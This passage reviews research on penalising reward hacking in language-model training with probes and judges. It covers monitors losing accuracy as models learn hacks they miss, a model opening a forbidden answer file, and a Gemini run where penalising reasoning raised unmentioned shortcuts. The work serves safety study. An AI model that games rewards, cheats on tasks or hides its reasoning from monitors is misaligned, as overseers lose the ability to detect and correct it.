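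When a monitor's errors are random, s and u stay fixed, because no style of answer is more likely than another to escape a flag. With a real monitor, s falls as training shifts the model towards the hacks the monitor misses. In the first three runs against the judge, its accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, dropped by 30–34% on the same runs, so a second judge may not provide an independent check. In the biography environment, the probe caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during RL.

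A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during RL. The model solved 19.4% of problems after training against GLM 5.1 and 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. Wong and colleagues say that more judges need testing before anyone relies on this pattern.

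The inequality also helps explain why easier exercises reduce hacking. On the hardest set, the model started with a success rate of 20%, so a penalty of 3.0 would require a gap of 0.8. On the easiest set, it started at 49%, so a gap of 0.51 would be enough. Easier exercises also reduced hacking in the monitored runs, where it began about 70 updates later on the easiest set than on the hardest.

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

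Wong and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty. With light penalties, the model kept hacking without needing to evade the monitor, because at 1.5 points per flag a hack still earns 2.0 under a perfect monitor, while an honest attempt earns 1.55. Heavier penalties let a less accurate monitor make honest attempts the better-rewarded choice. When the penalty rises from 3.0 to 6.0, the required gap between the flag rates for hacks and honest attempts falls from 0.65 to 0.325.

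A heavier penalty also gives the model more to gain from lowering the monitor's score by any means. To measure this pressure, the researchers divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 updates, before hacking emerged. Runs with a higher ratio hacked less, with a correlation of −0.65. They also showed more drift, meaning that the probe gave lower scores to the trained model's activations than to the original model's, but this correlation was much weaker, at −0.24. In the most extreme setting, where the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had double weight, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers in 40% of runs.

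Early in training, much of the pressure from a fixed penalty falls on honest answers. When Qwen3-4B hacks in 0.09% of its answers and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the rest, fewer than 2% of the flags are for hacks. The penalty therefore first trains the model to write honest answers that the monitor flags less often.

A more specific probe reduced hacking but did not reliably prevent drift. The researchers trained one on hacks from three unprotected runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place and saw neither an outbreak of hacking nor drift. In seven new runs with different random seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted down by 0.32, about as much as the original probe's (0.24). A monitor can therefore deteriorate even while the model behaves well. Few developers could afford to do every large training run twice to get a probe that fits it exactly.

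In the other two environments, the researchers combined several improvements, including lower flagging thresholds, easier tasks and a stronger judge. In medical chat, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points and the probe by 9. The researchers conclude that no method fully removed hacking without reducing performance, though the judge in medical chat came close.

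### Dropping flagged answers

Screening removes flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. In the coding experiment, screening with the probe caused no drift, but the model still learned hacks that the probe missed. Screening with the judge had no benefit over a penalty.

Screening out flagged answers removes the training signal against hacking that a penalty provides. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains 12 failures, which earn 0.5 each, and four hacks, which earn 3.5 each, and the monitor flags three of the hacks. With a penalty of 6.0, each flagged hack scores −2.5 and the group average is 0.125. The flagged hacks are each 2.625 below the average and the missed one is 3.375 above it, so the combined push on hacking is −4.5. With screening, the three flagged hacks are removed and the missed one is 2.77 above the new average, so the only remaining push on hacking is upwards.

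Screening can fail even when it removes every instance of the behaviour. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles whose target number was in a file that the prompt told the model not to open. Under ordinary RL, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Dropping those attempts from training prevented this in only one of three runs. One possible reason is that training makes failed honest attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability can go to opening the file, which the remaining data does nothing to counteract.

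A reward penalty based on a probe's score worked much better. The model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end it solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. The improvement extended to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, where the solution was again in a forbidden file. The original model opened that file in 30% of attempts, ordinary RL on the arithmetic puzzles raised this to 99%, and the penalised versions opened it in at most 0.4%.

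Cheating is easier to prevent in this task than in the coding environment. The target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, so the model could learn to get the full reward without opening the file. When cheating brings no extra reward, even a modest penalty can be enough to discourage it.

### Frozen and refitted probes

The obvious response to a deteriorating monitor is to update it during training. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, compared frozen probes with probes that they refitted after every update of the model. They fine-tuned on the probe scores directly, with a KL penalty to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour and no task reward. For each token, the probe loss is

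Σ_k max( 0, 1 + z_k )

where z_k is the score of probe k, and a positive score indicates the unwanted behaviour. The loss is zero once every score is −1 or lower, so each constraint has a margin of 1. This is a rectified penalty applied to the activations at each token, which means that low scores on some tokens can't offset high scores on others.

The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, both of which readily answered harmful requests. StrongREJECT scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, meaning the activations satisfied all the constraints, but the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe.

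Training against refitted probes reduced harm substantially, and the selected models kept at least 95% of their performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. When Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single refitted probe, harmfulness fell from about 0.70 to 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against refitted dishonesty probes and measured honesty by testing whether the model contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

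Refitting needed no new labels, because the probes were retrained on the current model's activations for the same 1,500 labelled answers. This corrects for changes in how the model represents a given text, but it doesn't train the probes on new kinds of output. At the selected checkpoints for harmlessness, at most 1% of answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and a large share were disrupted text, especially on Mistral. Some of the reduction in harm therefore came from useless answers. The honesty-trained model's answers remained coherent.

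Whether the title's claim that training does not reduce monitorability holds depends on which monitor developers plan to use. Libon and colleagues trained new linear probes on the finished models. These detected harmfulness about as well as probes on the original models, with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 compared with 0.88–0.89. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Fel and colleagues instead tested the original probe, whose AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used for training was frozen or refitted. After 400 updates on Mistral it was 0.30, worse than chance. The information is still in the activations, but developers have to train a new probe to read it.

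Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, apply a similar idea to text. Every five updates, a language model checks a sample of recent answers for habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can then add a penalty for one of them, which a judge applies to later answers. After 200 updates, this method scored 3.80 on a counselling benchmark and 60.5 on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 3.37 and 54.8 for training on the reward model alone.

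These updates come with a delay. One stock opening spread through the counselling replies as fast as without the method, until a penalty explicitly covered it. The most common habits became much rarer after that but persisted at low rates until the end of training.

### Using the score as a reward or as a loss

Developers can subtract a probe's score from the reward, or add it to the training loss and let gradients pass through the probe into the model. The second option includes the scoring term of the two-part gradient, which lowers the probe's score on a fixed text without changing what the model writes.

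Fel and colleagues used their arithmetic puzzles to compare training with and without gradients passing through the probe's score. With these gradients, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. Without them, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The model had almost stopped opening the forbidden file in both cases, so its behaviour did not reveal that the probe had failed. A new linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97–0.98.

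Their harmlessness experiments gave a similar result. A reward based on a frozen copy of the original model reduced harmfulness to 0.01 on both Mistral and Llama, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the refitted probe loss. The original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.85. However, the frozen-copy reward led to more refusals of safe requests, 14–20% compared with 2–10% for the probe loss. These results come from one run per setting, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

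The longest comparison is in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026). They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 720 updates in the coding environment that Golechha and colleagues used to study the spread of hacking. Their main monitor compresses the activations the model has produced so far into a small state and computes a hacking score from it. They prepared the monitor before the model had learned to hack, using synthetic examples written by another language model, and kept it frozen throughout training.

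In the reward version, each flagged token reduced the model's reward by 4 points, and a heavily flagged answer also lost the 4 points for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs. The trained models also solved more new problems without hacking than models trained with no monitor. A simple linear probe did about as well as the more elaborate monitor.

The direct version added the monitor's score to the loss whenever the score exceeded a threshold. The researchers did three runs with each of four monitors, and hacking returned in 10 of the 12 runs. With the two versions of their own monitor, hacking stayed low for roughly the first 300 updates, so a shorter experiment could easily have made them look successful.

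After 720 updates, none of the monitors trained against in this way flagged any of 278 known hacks, even in the two runs where hacking stayed low. In its own runs, the main monitor still ranked hacking tokens above other tokens almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.99, but the scores had fallen below the alarm threshold. As with cost models that learn only rankings, a correct ranking is not enough to enforce a limit. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest recalibrating the thresholds or updating the monitors during training, but they have not tested either.

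The reward version did not work with every monitor. A detector based on the difference between average activations for hacking and honest text flagged so much ordinary text that the reward fell to zero, and the run stopped after 90 updates. The comparison also has a small flaw. The researchers used answers from a model that had learned to hack when setting their main monitor's alarm threshold, and a developer preparing a monitor in advance would not have those answers.

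### Whether a reward penalty alone causes drift

Researchers largely agree that a gradient through the probe can move a model's activations away from it. They disagree about ordinary reward penalties. Wong and colleagues found that such a penalty is sufficient, and they describe this as contrary to earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues. The later results of Fel and colleagues and of Ustaomeroglu and Qu seem to favour the other side, but the experiments differ in several ways:

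| | Wong and colleagues | Fel and colleagues, puzzles | Ustaomeroglu and Qu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Updates | 400 | 150 | 720 |
| Behaviour under the probe penalty | Most runs hacked | Forbidden file almost never opened | Hacking near zero |
| Text used to test the probe | The model's answers during training | Answers by the original model | Answers by another model that had learned to hack |
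| Effect on the original probe | Scores fell by 0.24 | Accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.87–0.90 | Still flagged nearly all known hacks |

The screening result is the strongest evidence that penalties cause drift. Screening used the same kind of probe in the same environment and caused no drift, so the drift under penalties is unlikely to be just a side effect of RL.

The amount of hacking that remained during training may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. A penalty can favour hacks with lower scores only if the model produces hacks during training. Wong and colleagues found that drift in the runs with the original probe appeared after hacking had become common. The other two studies had few violations left to reward. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the more specific probe drifted by 0.32 in new runs even though it suppressed hacking. The many false flags on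 honest answers could have contributed, since a penalty also rewards lower scores on those answers.

The tests also measure different things. A drop of 0.24 in the average score may not make a probe worse at separating good answers from bad ones, and a probe may still work on old text after it has begun to fail on text written by the trained model. The small loss of accuracy on the arithmetic puzzles may not be a response to the penalty, since it also occurred when a separate frozen model did the scoring and changing the policy's own activations brought no benefit.

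On this evidence, an ordinary reward penalty can cause drift, but it does much less damage than a gradient through the probe. Training length doesn't explain the disagreement, because the longest experiment found the least damage. To settle the question, researchers would need to run the same tests on the same model in both an easy and a hard environment.

### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

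*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar problem in a production training run, in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that relied on the model openly discussing its shortcuts could therefore have caught at most about 89% of them before the change and 64% afterwards. The run would have met a limit set at half the original rate of openly discussed shortcuts. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This was a single accidental run, not a controlled experiment, but it shows that the problem is not confined to small research models.

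Training can affect a model's reasoning even when the reward leaves it out. Baldo and colleagues found that habits also spread through their model's reasoning, although the reward model did not explicitly score it.

### Penalties, thresholds and true limits

None of these studies enforces a limit on a monitor's average score while RL maximises a task reward. Fel and colleagues formulate their problem as a limit on the unwanted concept, but they train with a penalty of preset weight and acknowledge that a finite weight may not enforce the limit exactly. In their arithmetic puzzles, the penalty depends on how an attempt's score compares with others in the same group, so it does not hold scores to a fixed level.

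Two of the other methods contain a threshold. Libon and colleagues' probe loss switches off when a token meets every constraint, but it does not compete with a task reward. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's direct penalty switches off below a score threshold and competes with a task reward, but its weight stays the same however often the model exceeds the threshold. Neither method limits how often violations may occur.

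The closest experiments with true limits are Safe RLHF, which limited the average output of a learned cost model, and the work of Beigi and colleagues, who limited a learned hacking score. Both mainly report on the model's behaviour and don't establish whether a monitor becomes unreliable more slowly under a limit than under a penalty.

There is some reason to expect a limit to work better than a fixed penalty, because a limit doesn't reward fooling the monitor while the flagged rate stays below it. A fixed penalty light enough to avoid creating that pressure early in training is also too light to stop hacking later. A Lagrange multiplier could start at zero and rise once hacks became common, so developers would not have to choose one penalty weight for both stages.

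This advantage would be smaller in practice because the flagged rate in a single batch is noisy, so developers would need to average over many batches. Averaging would slow the multiplier's response, and hacking can take over within ten updates, as it did in the arithmetic puzzles.

A limit would also not help once a monitor has failed. In the direct-penalty runs, a multiplier that depended on the alarms would have fallen towards zero, even in those where the model was hacking again.
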